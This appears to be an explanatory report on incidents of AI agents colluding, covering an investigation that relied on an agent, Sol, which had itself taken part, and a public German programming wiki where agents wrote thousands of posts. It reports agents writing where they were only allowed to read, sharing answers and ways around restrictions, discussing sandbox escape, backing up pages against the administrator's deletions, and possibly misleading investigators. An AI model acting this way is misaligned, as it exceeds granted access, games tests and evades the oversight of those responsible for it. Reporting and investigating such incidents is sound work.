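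A more serious problem was that Sol had taken part in the incident. It had cooperated with other agents in things it knew were out of bounds, and the investigators were using it to judge agents that included copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They write that they might not have noticed, and that reading about agents colluding could have made Sol more inclined to collude.

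Some of the investigators' findings depend much less on Sol than others do. The message counts come mainly from text-pattern searches, which anyone with the data could repeat. To check whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, the investigators had an agent look for the author of each of 100 random messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. OpenAI repeated an earlier version of this check on a larger sample. It also supplied 20 exact times, which the investigators compared with their own estimates. The findings about why agents acted as they did are weaker because they rest largely on Sol's reading of long transcripts and the passages it selected.

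OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could see. It set the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from their report. During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They got a nearly complete set only on the third visit. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for this access. The investigators acknowledge that they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future, but they stand by its conclusions.

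### A second board on a public wiki

On 4 September, four researchers described another message board in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were only supposed to read the web, but they had found a way to write to the wiki.

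The posts and their dates are well documented because the wiki kept a history of nearly all its edits. Agents first wrote to it on 24 May to save lists of useful links. On 16 June activity jumped, and the agents began to message each other directly, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages, it made a backup page for the others. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 different agent names, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

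The researchers could see what the agents wrote but not their reasoning, so they inferred that the agents belonged to OpenAI and were answering timed questions by searching the web. Ars Technica suggests that the agents were taking a hacking test instead, but the questions they copied onto the wiki support the researchers' explanation. The researchers also think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

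The most serious inference about the board is that OpenAI discovered it and shut it down without telling anyone. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, a day before the edits stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The timing suggests a shutdown, but the agents' run could also have ended on schedule.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan. It described the incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. It promised a reporting framework but didn't say when it had learned about the wiki. Reuters quoted unnamed employees who said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

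Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that within days, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used. OpenAI's researchers had told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July attack had been improvising several kinds of message boards since at least May.
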